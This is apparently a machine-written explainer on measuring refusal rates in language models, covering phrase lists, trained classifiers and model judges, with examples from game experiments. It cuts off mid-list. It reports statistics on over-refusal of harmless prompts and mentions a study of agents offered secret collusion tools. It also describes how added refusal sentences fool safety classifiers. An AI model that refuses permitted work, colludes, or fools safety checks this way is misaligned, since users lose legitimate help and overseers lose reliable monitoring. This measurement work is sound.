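# Detecting refusals in language model outputs and interpreting refusal rates in economic and game experiments

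## What counts as a refusal when a language model is asked to play a game?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Since at least 2022, researchers have had these models play the small games that experimental economists use to study people, and have interpreted the models' choices as signs of selfishness, fairness or strategy. But sometimes a model gives a refusal instead of a choice. A refusal here means a reply that declines to provide what the user asked for, whatever words it uses. The conclusions researchers can draw from the remaining choices depend on how often the models refused and whether the research method could detect it.

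Suppose a researcher describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and tells the model to answer with one word. The model might reply "cooperate", "As an AI I have no preferences", "I need more information", or with an unreadable string of characters. Of these, only "cooperate" is a move. The remark about preferences is a refusal if nothing follows it. A model that asks for more information may or may not play once it has an answer. The researcher can't infer from the unreadable string whether the model was willing to play, since a model that was trying to comply could have produced it.

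Suppose a researcher sends the request 100 times and gets 45 replies of "cooperate", 15 of "defect", 30 that mention a lack of preferences, 6 that ask for information and 4 unreadable strings. The model cooperated in 75% of the replies that gave a move, but in only 45% of all replies. A researcher who labels the other 40 replies "invalid" will suspect a formatting fault, even though the model declined to choose in 30 of them.

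### Three games and the moves they allow

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 dollars if they both cooperate and 1 dollar if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 dollars and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but if both defect, each gets 1 dollar instead of 3. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating alone.

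The dictator game has only one decision. A proposer divides 10 dollars with a receiver, who must accept the split. A purely selfish proposer would keep all 10, but people routinely give some away.

The ultimatum game adds a reply from the receiver. The proposer offers, say, 2 of the 10 dollars. If the receiver accepts, the proposer keeps 8 and the receiver gets 2. If the receiver rejects, both get nothing. Accepting any positive offer therefore earns the receiver more than rejecting it, but people typically reject unfair offers, as *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) recounts. How to interpret a rejection depends on the exact payoffs. Chan and colleagues used a variant in which the proposer keeps the 8 dollars even after a rejection, so rejecting punishes only the receiver. They chose this variant because they found it hard to write believable stories in which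 the proposer's money also disappeared.

### Refusing to play and saying no inside the game

In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer is a legal move, so a model that turns down an offer of 2 dollars has played the game. A model that replies "I won't take part in bargaining over money" has refused to play, because it has given no move. A workable test is whether the payoffs can be calculated from the reply and the other player's move. "I refuse this offer" passes because both players get zero, and so does "I refuse to betray my partner" in a prisoner's dilemma, which amounts to cooperating. "I refuse to answer" fails because no payoffs can be calculated from it.

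Researchers use words such as "rejection" both for turning down an offer in a game and for declining to answer a prompt, so the word alone does not show which one a paper counted. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), receivers in the ultimatum game answer ACCEPT or REJECT, and the "rejection rate" is the share of offers turned down. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of safe prompts that models tend to refuse, also reports rejection rates, but it counts the prompts that a model would not answer. The two rates are not comparable, because the first reflects a preference for fairness and the second a reluctance to answer.

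"Refusal" can also mean declining an option within a game. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), models compete with other players and can accept or decline a secret tool, and a "refusal" means declining the tool. In all 40 refusals the researchers collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model appealed to fairness or the integrity of the game, and in 11 it said it was willing to lose rather than take the tool. The model was still a player in the game, so a count of refusals to play should exclude these cases.

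A permitted answer can contain the word "refuse." In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave models a scenario in which a dying mother asks for help to end her life. One of the two permitted answers was "I refuse to assist in suicide," so a model that repeats that sentence has answered the question.

### From full refusal to plain compliance

Several kinds of reply fall between an outright refusal and a clear answer. They are easy to see in the dictator game, where the answer should be a number. For example, the model might be asked how many of 10 dollars it gives away.

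| Reply | Kind | Amount to record |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't take part in this." | Full refusal | None |
| "I can explain what economists have learned from this game." | Indirect refusal, which offers something else | None |
| "I would give some of it, depending on the circumstances." | Partial refusal, which withholds the core of the answer | None |
| "Do I know the other person?" | Clarifying question | None yet |
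| "As an AI I have no use for money, but I would give 5." | Disclaimer followed by an answer | 5 |
| "5" | Plain compliance | 5 |

Cui and colleagues published one scheme for dividing this range, in which a model sorts replies into three classes. A direct answer is any direct attempt to respond, however inaccurate. In a direct refusal, the responding model says that it will not answer or that the question should not be answered. An indirect refusal offers an alternative without answering the original question. Their rejection rate includes both kinds of refusal, though indirect ones made up only a small part of it. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) still use this scheme to sort replies in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*.

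Some game replies don't clearly fit any of the three classes. A clarifying question, for example, is not an attempt to answer, a statement of unwillingness or an offer of an alternative. In an experiment that sends one prompt and reads one reply, a model that asks a question never makes a move. In a longer conversation, the researcher could answer the question. It seems safest to count such replies separately.

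Partial refusals cause more disagreement because they often lack a telltale phrase. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes "partial compliance" as general information that a user cannot act on, given without an "I'm sorry, I cannot". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed human labellers to mark a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. The same reply could count as a direct answer under the rule of Cui and colleagues. Instead of using classes, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has a model score each reply from 0 (a complete refusal) to 100 (a direct answer), with 50 for heavy hedging. These scores record degrees of refusal, but anyone who wants a refusal rate from them must still pick a cut-off.

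*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful rule for games, which is to label a reply by whether it delivers the requested output, regardless of what it announces. Models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or do the reverse. In a sample of 3,200 prompts and replies, drawn from 16 models and 200 harmful requests, 77% of the replies did not deliver, 4% delivered in part and 17% delivered in full. The provider's safety filter stopped the remaining 2%, which the researchers counted separately. One in ten of the replies that did not deliver never directly negated the request. Harmful requests are very different from splitting 10 dollars, so these shares are little guide to how often models refuse to play games, but the labelling rule is easy to apply to games. A reply that includes "As an AI" may or may not be a refusal, so the coder has to check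 whether a move follows. In the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, some disclaimers came with a preference and others did not.

### Invalid responses that are not refusals

A response is invalid if it contains no recognizable permitted answer. Causes include refusal to play, a wrong format and confusion. Scherrer and colleagues were early in reporting refusals and invalid answers as separate rates. They gave 28 models 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, each with two possible actions, and used fixed rules to match each reply to one of the actions. For most models, around 1% of replies or fewer matched neither action, and the smaller models did worse in the clear-cut scenarios.

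Their refusal figures show how much judgement the separation takes. In the clear-cut scenarios only one model, Google's PaLM 2, refused, on about 1% of queries, and it did so by returning an empty string. Li and colleagues would attribute an empty reply to the provider's filter and not count it as a refusal in the model's own words. Several small models began their replies with "I cannot", but the researchers did not count these as refusals, because the prompt contained those words (in an instruction not to start with them) and random text often followed. In the ambiguous scenarios, small models also replied with a bare "I cannot ...", which the researchers did count as a refusal. As a result, three small models show relatively high refusal rates, along with PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The small models may have been declining in the ambiguous scenarios and echoing the prompt in the clear-cut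 ones, but the opening words alone are not enough to tell.

Technical faults can also be mislabeled as refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs in which language models tried to break into a test system. The log listed 91 refusals by Claude, but all 91 were messages that the server was overloaded. The same software would have labeled a refusal written in ordinary prose without the expected tag as "unknown", so the log could have both overstated refusals and missed real ones.

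### The refusal rate and the errors of a detector

The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests sent. Researchers should also report the unit they counted and how they handled filtered requests and retries. The choice of unit can greatly change the rate. If a model plays 100 games of ten rounds and refuses one round in each of 10 games, it has refused 1% of requests, but 10% of games contain a refusal.

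*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports how often ten models refused to write posts supporting false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 13 of 540 claims (2.4%), Claude Opus 5 for 3 of 540 (0.6%), and the other eight models for none. The main results exclude refused claims from their denominators, so they describe only what happened after a model agreed to write.

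The refusal count also depends on the detector used to sort the replies, which can be a list of phrases, a trained program or another language model. Suppose careful human readers find 50 real refusals among 1,000 replies, and a detector flags 40 replies as refusals.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real refusal | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not a refusal | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

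Precision is the share of flagged replies that are refusals, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of refusals that the detector flags, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Specificity is the share of non-refusals that it does not flag, here 940 of 950, or about 0.99. The measured refusal rate is 4% and the true rate is 5%. The gap is only one percentage point because the 10 false alarms offset half of the 20 misses.

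Precision is the easiest of the three to check because it requires reading only the flagged replies. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), hand-coding confirmed 63 of 67 flagged replies as refusals, a precision of 0.94. The other four were substantive answers that contained a refusal phrase. Checking recall requires reading replies that the detector did not flag, and when refusals are rare, finding a few means reading a great many replies.

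Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is calculated as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own overall rates but assigned labels at random. In the table, the detector and the human readers agree on 970 of 1,000 replies, so pₒ is 0.97. By chance, they would agree on "refusal" for 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 of replies and on "not a refusal" for 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, so pₑ is 0.914. Kappa is then 0.056 / 0.086, or about 0.65. For comparison, when Maskey and colleagues checked their model judge against one from another developer, the two agreed on 95.2% of the replies that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.899.

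Raw agreement makes a detector look better than it is when refusals are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the human readers on 95% of the 1,000 replies, with a specificity of 1, a recall of 0 and a kappa of 0. Kappa is also hard to interpret when cases are very rare. When Li and colleagues had two models check 75 refusals for hedging, one model flagged none and the other flagged one. They agreed on 74 of 75, but kappa was 0. If both had flagged none, kappa would have been undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The same problem arises in an experiment with almost no refusals, where the raw table of counts is more informative than any single coefficient.

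### From a low refusal rate to a claim about strategy

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between a sure payoff and a gamble, a task with no opposing player. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused no calls. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many that the researchers left it out of the analysis, so their conclusion that newer models increasingly pick the option with the higher average payoff doesn't cover it. Its refusal rate also depended on the order of the options. In one scenario, about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came as a code from a safety filter, so some or all of them may be the provider's doing.

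In games with other players, a model's near-zero refusal rate does not by itself show that its choices reflect strategy, meaning that they depend on the payoffs and on what the other players are likely to do. That conclusion takes two steps. The measurement step, from the recorded count to the model's actual behaviour, fails if the detector missed refusals, if the answer format left no room for them, or if they were lost from the data before being counted. Measurement faults can also be mistaken for findings. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same work, which had taken identical ratings for all models as a sign that they had solved a coordination game with ease. The scoring program gave both players the same score in every game, so the ratings would have been identical however the models played.

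Even a perfect count of refusals does not show that a model's answers were strategic. A model that replies "cooperate" to every prompt has a refusal rate of zero, but it would still give that reply if the researcher swapped all the payoffs.

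## How does keyword matching find refusals, and when does it fail?

The simplest way to find refusals is keyword matching, which searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It takes almost no computation and works well when models decline in stock phrases. It produces a false alarm when a model writes "I can't" while making a move, and a miss when a model declines politely without using any phrase on the list.

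### The algorithm

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, describe a detector that consists of six phrases and one rule. The phrases are "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". The program works as follows:

1. Take the text of the reply.
2. Convert every letter to lowercase, so that "Sorry" and "sorry" look the same.
3. Search the text for each of the six phrases, at any position.
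4. Return "refusal" if at least one phrase occurs, and "not a refusal" otherwise.

The program compares characters and ignores where words begin and end. "It is notable that both players gain" contains the characters "it is not", so the program flags it. A blank reply or an unreadable string contains none of the phrases, so the program classifies it as "not a refusal" even though it doesn't include a move.

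The table shows what the list does with four invented replies to a prisoner's dilemma.

| Reply | Phrase found | Result | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I cannot take part in this game." | "sorry", "cannot" | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I can't trust the other player, so I defect." | "can't" | Refusal (false alarm) | Move: defect |
| "Games about money aren't really my thing, but I'd be glad to explain the theory." | None | Not a refusal (miss) | Refusal |
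| "I cooperate, because we both gain." | None | Not a refusal | Move: cooperate |

Two of the four replies are refusals and the list flags two, so the measured refusal rate of 50% is correct even though half of the labels are wrong. The model cooperated once and defected once, but a researcher who drops the flagged replies, which include the defection, sees only cooperation. More data would not fix this if the model tends to explain defection with "I can't trust" or "I can't risk". The list would also flag a rejection in the ultimatum game such as "Sorry, 2 dollars is too little, so I reject".

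Zhang and colleagues used their list for an easier task than measuring a refusal rate. They wanted to know which layers of a model (its successive stages of computation) make it refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill time". They strengthened and weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and compared the number of flagged replies. An error that affects both versions equally cancels out in this comparison, but not when a researcher reports a single refusal rate.

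### Matching anywhere or only at the start

A program can also check only the opening words of a reply. Refusals often come at the start, and a listed phrase that appears late in a long reply is more likely to be part of an answer. But this check can miss a refusal that begins with a courtesy, as in "Thanks for explaining the rules. I cannot take part."

*Refusal Is Not Scored* searched whole replies for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and flagged 67 replies, of which 63 were real refusals. In 54 of the flagged replies the phrase came at the very start, and all 54 were refusals. In the other 13 it came later, and these included all four false alarms, each at least 495 characters long. Matching only at the start would have removed the false alarms but missed nine refusals, or 14% of those the broader rule found. In a second set of replies from the same study, 90 of 91 matches were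 at the start, so it hardly mattered whether the rule searched the whole reply. Every confirmed refusal came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the share of refusals that start with one of these phrases could easily differ for another model.

Matching only at the start of a response still counts "I can't trust the other player, so I defect" as a refusal, because it opens with the listed phrase "I can't". Longer phrases such as "I can't help with" avoid this error but miss more real refusals.

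### Searching for the answer first

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues asked three models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. They first tried to detect refusals with a published string-matching method, but it raised many false alarms by flagging replies in which the model complained about the request and then answered it. They call such replies soft refusals. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that its decision "cannot be influenced" by race or age, dwelt on the information it lacked, and finally answered "yes". The six-phrase list would flag that reply because it contains the word "cannot".

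Their repair changes the order of the search:

1. Replace every symbol with a space, convert the text to lowercase, and delete phrases in which "yes" or "no" is not an answer, such as "yes or no" and "there are no".
2. Search for phrases that give an answer, such as "would be yes" or "leaning towards no". If one occurs, record that answer and stop.
3. Search for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", "I apologize" and "as an AI". If one occurs, record a refusal and stop.
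4. Otherwise, record the first "yes" or "no" in the text. If there is neither, record a refusal.

For a prisoner's dilemma, step 2 would search for phrases such as "I defect" and "I cooperate". The reply about trust then counts as a defection, because the program finds the move before it looks for "can't". The polite deflection contains no answer, refusal phrase or move, so step 4 correctly records a refusal. All four invented replies now have the correct label.

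Step 4 can also mix refusals with other invalid responses, because it records any unreadable string as a refusal. Researchers can avoid this by labeling these replies separately and reading them. A reply that names a move without making it causes a worse error. For example, "I'd rather explain why people cooperate" would count as cooperation. In the dictator game, a program that took the first number it found would record "Dividing 10 dollars isn't for me" as a gift of 10 dollars.

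Mallari and colleagues inspected the results by hand and report near-perfect precision and recall for all three models, but they give no counts. They had also added phrases from these models' replies to the parser, so it may do less well on other models.

### How often phrase lists err

Four papers from 2026 compared phrase lists with human labels, and in two of them the main problem was missed refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxin proteins and sampled 200 of the replies. Human readers found 94 refusals (47%). The researchers then searched the replies for 31 phrases from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and this search classified 28.5% of them as refusals. Its precision was 93.0%, but its recall was only 56.4% because it missed 41 refusals, most of them worded indirectly.

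In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled 50 replies by a small reasoning model to harmful instructions. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. The phrase list found 36% of the refusals and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy of 68% implies that 25 of the replies were refusals and the list found 9 of them. With so few refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the share found (a range of values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 20% to 55%. The interval for Quan and colleagues runs from about 46% to 66%. Because the two overlap, these samples alone don't show that phrase lists do worse on reasoning models.

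The detector in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite problem and flagged too many replies as refusals. It used regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for variants of a phrase. The paper studied 2,390 requests for help from students defending computer networks in a college competition. In a check of 200 replies, the patterns flagged 50.0% as refusals, while human raters, by majority vote, flagged only 35.0%. The two methods agreed on 80.0% of replies, with a kappa of 0.60. These figures imply 35 false alarms and 5 misses, so recall was about 93% but precision was only 65%.

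Campbell and colleagues conclude that the refusal rates they report are upper bounds. That would follow if their sample of 200 replies resembled the full set. The paper describes the sample as random, but the patterns flagged 50.0% of it and only 12.2% of all replies, which is very unlikely in a plain random draw. If the researchers instead drew 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies, refusals the patterns missed would make up 5% of the unflagged replies, or about 105 of the 2,099 in the full set. About 102 of the 291 flagged replies would be false alarms. The two kinds of error would roughly cancel, and the reported rate would be about right instead of too high.

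The best result for string matching comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Three of them labelled every reply. String matching agreed with them on 90.0% of the 401 replies to which all three gave the same label, with a kappa of 0.80. This figure excludes the hardest cases, such as replies that ask for clarification or mention a limitation before giving partial help. Across all replies, string matching agreed with the individual labellers 84.1% to 87.6% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 89.7% to 95.3% of the time.

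The table compares the four checks. Some of the counts, and the kappa for Yang and colleagues, were calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | Replies | Refusals found | Refusals missed | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 200 | 53 | 41 | 4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Campbell and colleagues | 200 | 65 | 5 | 35 | 80.0% | 0.60 |
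| Joad and colleagues | 401 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 90.0% | 0.80 |

Quan et al. and Campbell et al. report almost the same agreement, but one keyword list greatly underestimated the refusal rate and the other greatly overestimated it. Readers therefore can't tell from an agreement figure alone whether a refusal count is too high or too low.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of phrases. The lists that missed many refusals relied on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which seldom appear in helpful answers but don't cover indirect refusals. Campbell and colleagues also searched for warnings, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". In cybersecurity, a helpful reply may well call a file potentially malicious or explain what a tool could be used for, so searching for these phrases can produce false alarms.

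None of the four papers checked replies from games. Players explain their moves in terms of trust, risk and what they can't afford, so their wording can match a listed phrase even when they aren't refusing. False alarms are also more likely when a model explains its reasoning than when it answers with one word, because a longer reply gives a listed phrase more chances to appear. A researcher has to hand-label a sample of game replies to find out how well a list works on them.

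### The same list can err in opposite directions

Keyword matching can also overcount refusals for one model and undercount them for another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected 7,664 different prompts from ten public test sets: 5,914 harmless, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Jordan sent each prompt once to each of six models, always in a fresh conversation, for a total of 45,984 conversations. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models, neither from the company that made the tested model, both labelled it as one. Jordan separately logged requests that a provider's filter had stopped.

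Jordan also applied a standard list of refusal phrases to the replies and reports the result for two models.

| Model | Refusal rate by phrase list | Refusal rate by two judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 opened its refusals with conversational wording that wasn't on the list. If the judges were right, at most 64% of the flagged GPT-5 mini replies were refusals, and the list found at most 61% of the refusals by Opus 5. The list also exaggerates the difference between the models, because GPT-5 mini refused 4.7 times as often as Opus 5 by the list's count but only 1.8 times as often by the judges' count.

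The judges' figures are also inexact. Jordan hand-labelled 100 replies, chosen mainly from the difficult cases. The judges had agreed with each other on 89 of them, and Jordan's label matched theirs on 81. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges had labelled the reply a refusal or partial refusal and Jordan labelled it compliance. If the judges overcounted refusals in the full set too, the true gap is smaller than the table shows for Opus 5 and larger for GPT-5 mini. The judges also had a separate label for partial compliance, so some GPT-5 mini replies that opened with a refusal phrase may have been partial refusals rather than full answers. Neither point is likely to explain why keyword matching undercounts refusals for Opus 5 and overcounts them for GPT-5 mini.

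Keyword matching can distort experiments that compare how often models refuse to play. If one model starts its moves with "I'm sorry to do this" and another declines with "I'd prefer to sit this one out", a phrase list will count more refusals for the first model, although only the second one refused.

### How an apostrophe hid 20 refusals

Even a good keyword list can miss refusals because the straight apostrophe (') and the curly apostrophe (’) are different characters, though they look almost the same. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe does not find "can’t" with a curly one.

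*Refusal Is Not Scored* compares Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 60 prompts about North Koreans and 60 about Americans, on topics such as housing assistance and assigning tasks at work. The original search pattern recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed 20 refusals written with curly ones, all of them about North Koreans.

| | North Korean prompts | American prompts | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
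| Straight apostrophe only | 38 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 71 | 1.15 |
| Both apostrophes | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 91 | 1.76 |

With the original pattern, the model seemed to refuse prompts about the two groups at similar rates. When the researchers matched both straight and curly apostrophes, they found that it had refused almost every prompt about North Koreans and just over half of those about Americans. If curly apostrophes had been equally common in both groups, the original pattern would still have undercounted refusals, but the ratio between the groups would have changed little.

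The six-phrase rule of Zhang and colleagues, as they describe it, could fail in the same way, because converting text to lowercase does not change an apostrophe. The parser of Mallari and colleagues should avoid this problem because it first replaces every symbol with a space, which turns both forms of "can't" into "can t", and it treats the phrases on its list the same way.

### Why some researchers still use phrase lists

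Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) still use string matching to count refusals of harmless prompts, and they publish their full list of strings. They judge replies to harmful prompts with a trained model because they want a detector that accounts for meaning.

The best argument for a fixed phrase list is that its results are reproducible. Anyone who applies the same list and normalisation to the same replies can get the same count, even years later, and can see exactly why the program flagged a reply. A judge model that runs on a company's servers may change or disappear. Jordan used three models as judges, and only GPT-5 mini was a fixed version. Lists are also cheap. Quan and colleagues had about 20,000 replies to sort and ruled out GPT-4o as a judge because of the cost, although they chose a smaller judge model that they could run themselves instead of a phrase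 list.

But a reproducible count can still be wrong. Publishing the list is also not enough to reproduce a count, since in the apostrophe case the same phrases gave either 71 or 91 refusals depending on a detail of the normalisation. Publishing the raw replies is a stronger safeguard, because others can then rerun the original list, correct it, or apply a different detector.

Keyword-matching errors matter more when the difference a researcher wants to explain is small. Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. For the model Gemma-2-9B, the keyword list flagged 90 replies (36.0%) after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, but only 2 (0.8%) after fine-tuning on examples that included written-out reasoning. Training on reasoning could have changed how the model words its refusals, but even if the list had found only 36% of them, as in the check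 by Yang and colleagues, 2 flagged replies would mean about 6 refusals, still far below 90. Differences in wording could more easily explain a smaller gap, such as the one between the 42.8% and 34.4% that Nguyen and colleagues report for two training methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

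## Are trained classifiers and model judges more reliable?

Trained classifiers and model judges detect many indirectly worded refusals that a phrase list misses. In the 2026 checks described below, they missed few refusals but wrongly labelled a fair number of other replies as refusals. Most of these checks used harmful or borderline requests, so researchers counting refusals in games still need to test the detector on game replies.

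### Training a refusal classifier

A refusal classifier is trained on replies that people have labelled. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built an early one for ChatGPT. They collected 1,706 replies to offensive and harmless prompts, sorted them by hand into types, merged the types into two labels, compliance and refusal, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the labels.

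The simplest program, logistic regression, gives a weight to every word and every phrase of two or three words. It adds up the weights in a reply and converts the sum into a probability of refusal. "Cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" raised the probability most, so the program works much like a phrase list learned from labelled replies. It labelled 90.6% of replies correctly. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 86.7%. BERT, a Google language model that takes each word's context into account, reached 96.5%.

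These accuracies need a baseline. About 62% of the replies were compliant, so a program that labelled everything "compliance" would have scored 62%.

A classifier also learns its labellers' definition of refusal. Reuter and Schulze counted 21 replies as refusals because ChatGPT disavowed an answer before giving it. A classifier trained on such labels could flag "As an AI I have no use for money, but I would give 5" as a refusal, even though it contains a valid move.

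### Current classifiers

WildGuard, released in 2024, is a language model with 7 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and a reply and separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard and four other refusal classifiers on 1,688 prompts and replies with known labels.

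| Classifier | Recall | Specificity | Label changed by an added refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 98.0% | 88.6% | 51.5% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 98.9% | 88.7% | 30.4% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 99.3% | 89.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 98.6% | 81.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99.6% | 82.6% | 13.5% |

All five found at least 98% of the refusals, but they also flagged 10% to 19% of the replies that were not refusals. For WildGuard, the published figures imply that about a third of the test replies were refusals and that 81% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

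That precision would be much lower in an experiment with few refusals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 game replies are refusals and WildGuard has the same recall and specificity as in the test. It would flag about 10 real refusals and 113 other replies, so the measured refusal rate would be 12% when the true rate is 1%. The false-alarm rate in games may be much lower, since a classifier is unlikely to mistake the single word "cooperate" for a refusal, but a long explanation of why the model can't trust its opponent is harder to classify.

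When a classifier flags almost nothing, its recall matters more than its specificity. If WildGuard flagged only 1 of 1,000 game replies, and its recall was as high on them as on the test set, it could have missed only a few refusals.

Joad and colleagues used WildGuard on a wider range of refusals, including replies to requests that lacked information or exceeded the model's abilities. A refusal to play a game is more like these refusals than like a refusal to help with a crime.

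A reply that WildGuard does not label as a refusal may still contain no answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers gave unsafe prompts to a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions. Of the replies that WildGuard did not label as refusals, it labelled only 62% as harmful, and some of those just repeated the request. In a game, researchers therefore have to check separately that a reply not labelled as a refusal contains a move.

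Despite its name, the SORRY-Bench judge is also a trained classifier, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human refusal labels. Quan and colleagues used it to sort replies in their toxin study. In their simulations, its errors changed the study's final measure by at most 1.5 percentage points. But that measure counted only replies containing a protein sequence that passed several later screens. A missed refusal would rarely affect it, because a refusal usually has no sequence to screen. The same miss would directly lower a refusal rate, so the 1.5-point figure is weak evidence that the judge counts refusals accurately.

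### Refusal-like sentences mislead classifiers too

The last column of the table comes from an experiment on 282 harmful replies. Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of each reply but left the harmful material unchanged, so the reply was still not a refusal in substance. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed the classifier's label from compliance to refusal. With WildGuard, this happened for about half of the replies. On average, a single sentence changed the label in a third of cases.

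LlamaGuard3, a safety classifier from Meta, does not label refusals, but the added sentences also affected its harm label. At least one of them changed the label from harmful to harmless for 6.4% of replies with the 8-billion-parameter version and 18.1% with the 1-billion version. WildGuard's harm label changed for 37.7% of replies. Neutral sentences changed it for only 0.7%, so the refusal wording was responsible rather than the extra text in itself.

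A classifier can therefore make the same mistake as a phrase list. For example, it could label "I'm sorry, I can't risk it, so I defect" a refusal because of its opening words, even though the reply chooses a move. Feng and colleagues didn't test game replies, but their result is a good reason to include such cases in any check.

They also partly repaired WildGuard by switching off 8.6% of its internal components, chosen because they contributed to the error. Added refusal sentences then changed the refusal label for only 2.9% of replies, and specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.5%. But recall fell from 98.0% to 93.1%, so the repaired classifier missed more than three times as many refusals. This makes it less suitable for showing that refusals were rare.

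### Why a safety classifier cannot count refusals

A safety classifier such as LlamaGuard-3 detects harmful text. A polite refusal to split 10 dollars and a move that splits the money equally are both harmless, so the classifier should label both "safe", and its labels would not distinguish the refusal from the move.

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by running LlamaGuard-3 on replies from four versions of the model Gemma-2-9B to 250 harmless prompts and comparing its results with those of their phrase list.

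| Version of Gemma | Refusal rate by LlamaGuard-3 | Refusal rate by phrase list |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Trained on example answers | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Trained on examples with written-out reasoning | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.8% | 31.6% |

Judged by LlamaGuard-3, all three trained versions would seem to refuse almost nothing, whereas the phrase list suggests that two of them refused about a third of the prompts. Phrase lists make errors too, but a gap of 90 flagged replies against none is far too large for a few false positives to explain.

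The pattern reverses for the base model, where LlamaGuard-3 flagged 8 replies and the phrase list flagged 1. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the phrase list missed refusals because base models don't use stock phrases. A simpler explanation is that LlamaGuard-3 classified the 8 replies as unsafe, and unsafe replies need not be refusals.

A reply can also be safe without being the refusal a company wanted. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a refund chatbot that answers a question about self-harm kindly and safely, although its operator wanted it to avoid the subject. A safety classifier would label that reply safe. When they tested two chatbots for a Singapore government agency, model judges worked best for detecting refusals because the two bots worded their replies very differently. They advise organisations to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally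 against human labels.

### How a model judge applies a rubric

A model judge is a general-purpose language model that labels replies according to written instructions, called a rubric. A researcher can change its definition of refusal by editing the rubric, whereas a trained classifier would need new labelled examples.

Jordan used model judges to test whether a model that has just refused a large request is more willing to grant a smaller one. The procedure had four steps:

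1. Give a judge the final request and the reply, but not the name of the model, the experimental condition or the earlier conversation.
2. Ask it to choose one of four labels: complied, partial, refused or clarify.
3. Repeat this with a second judge. Neither judge comes from the company that made the model under test.
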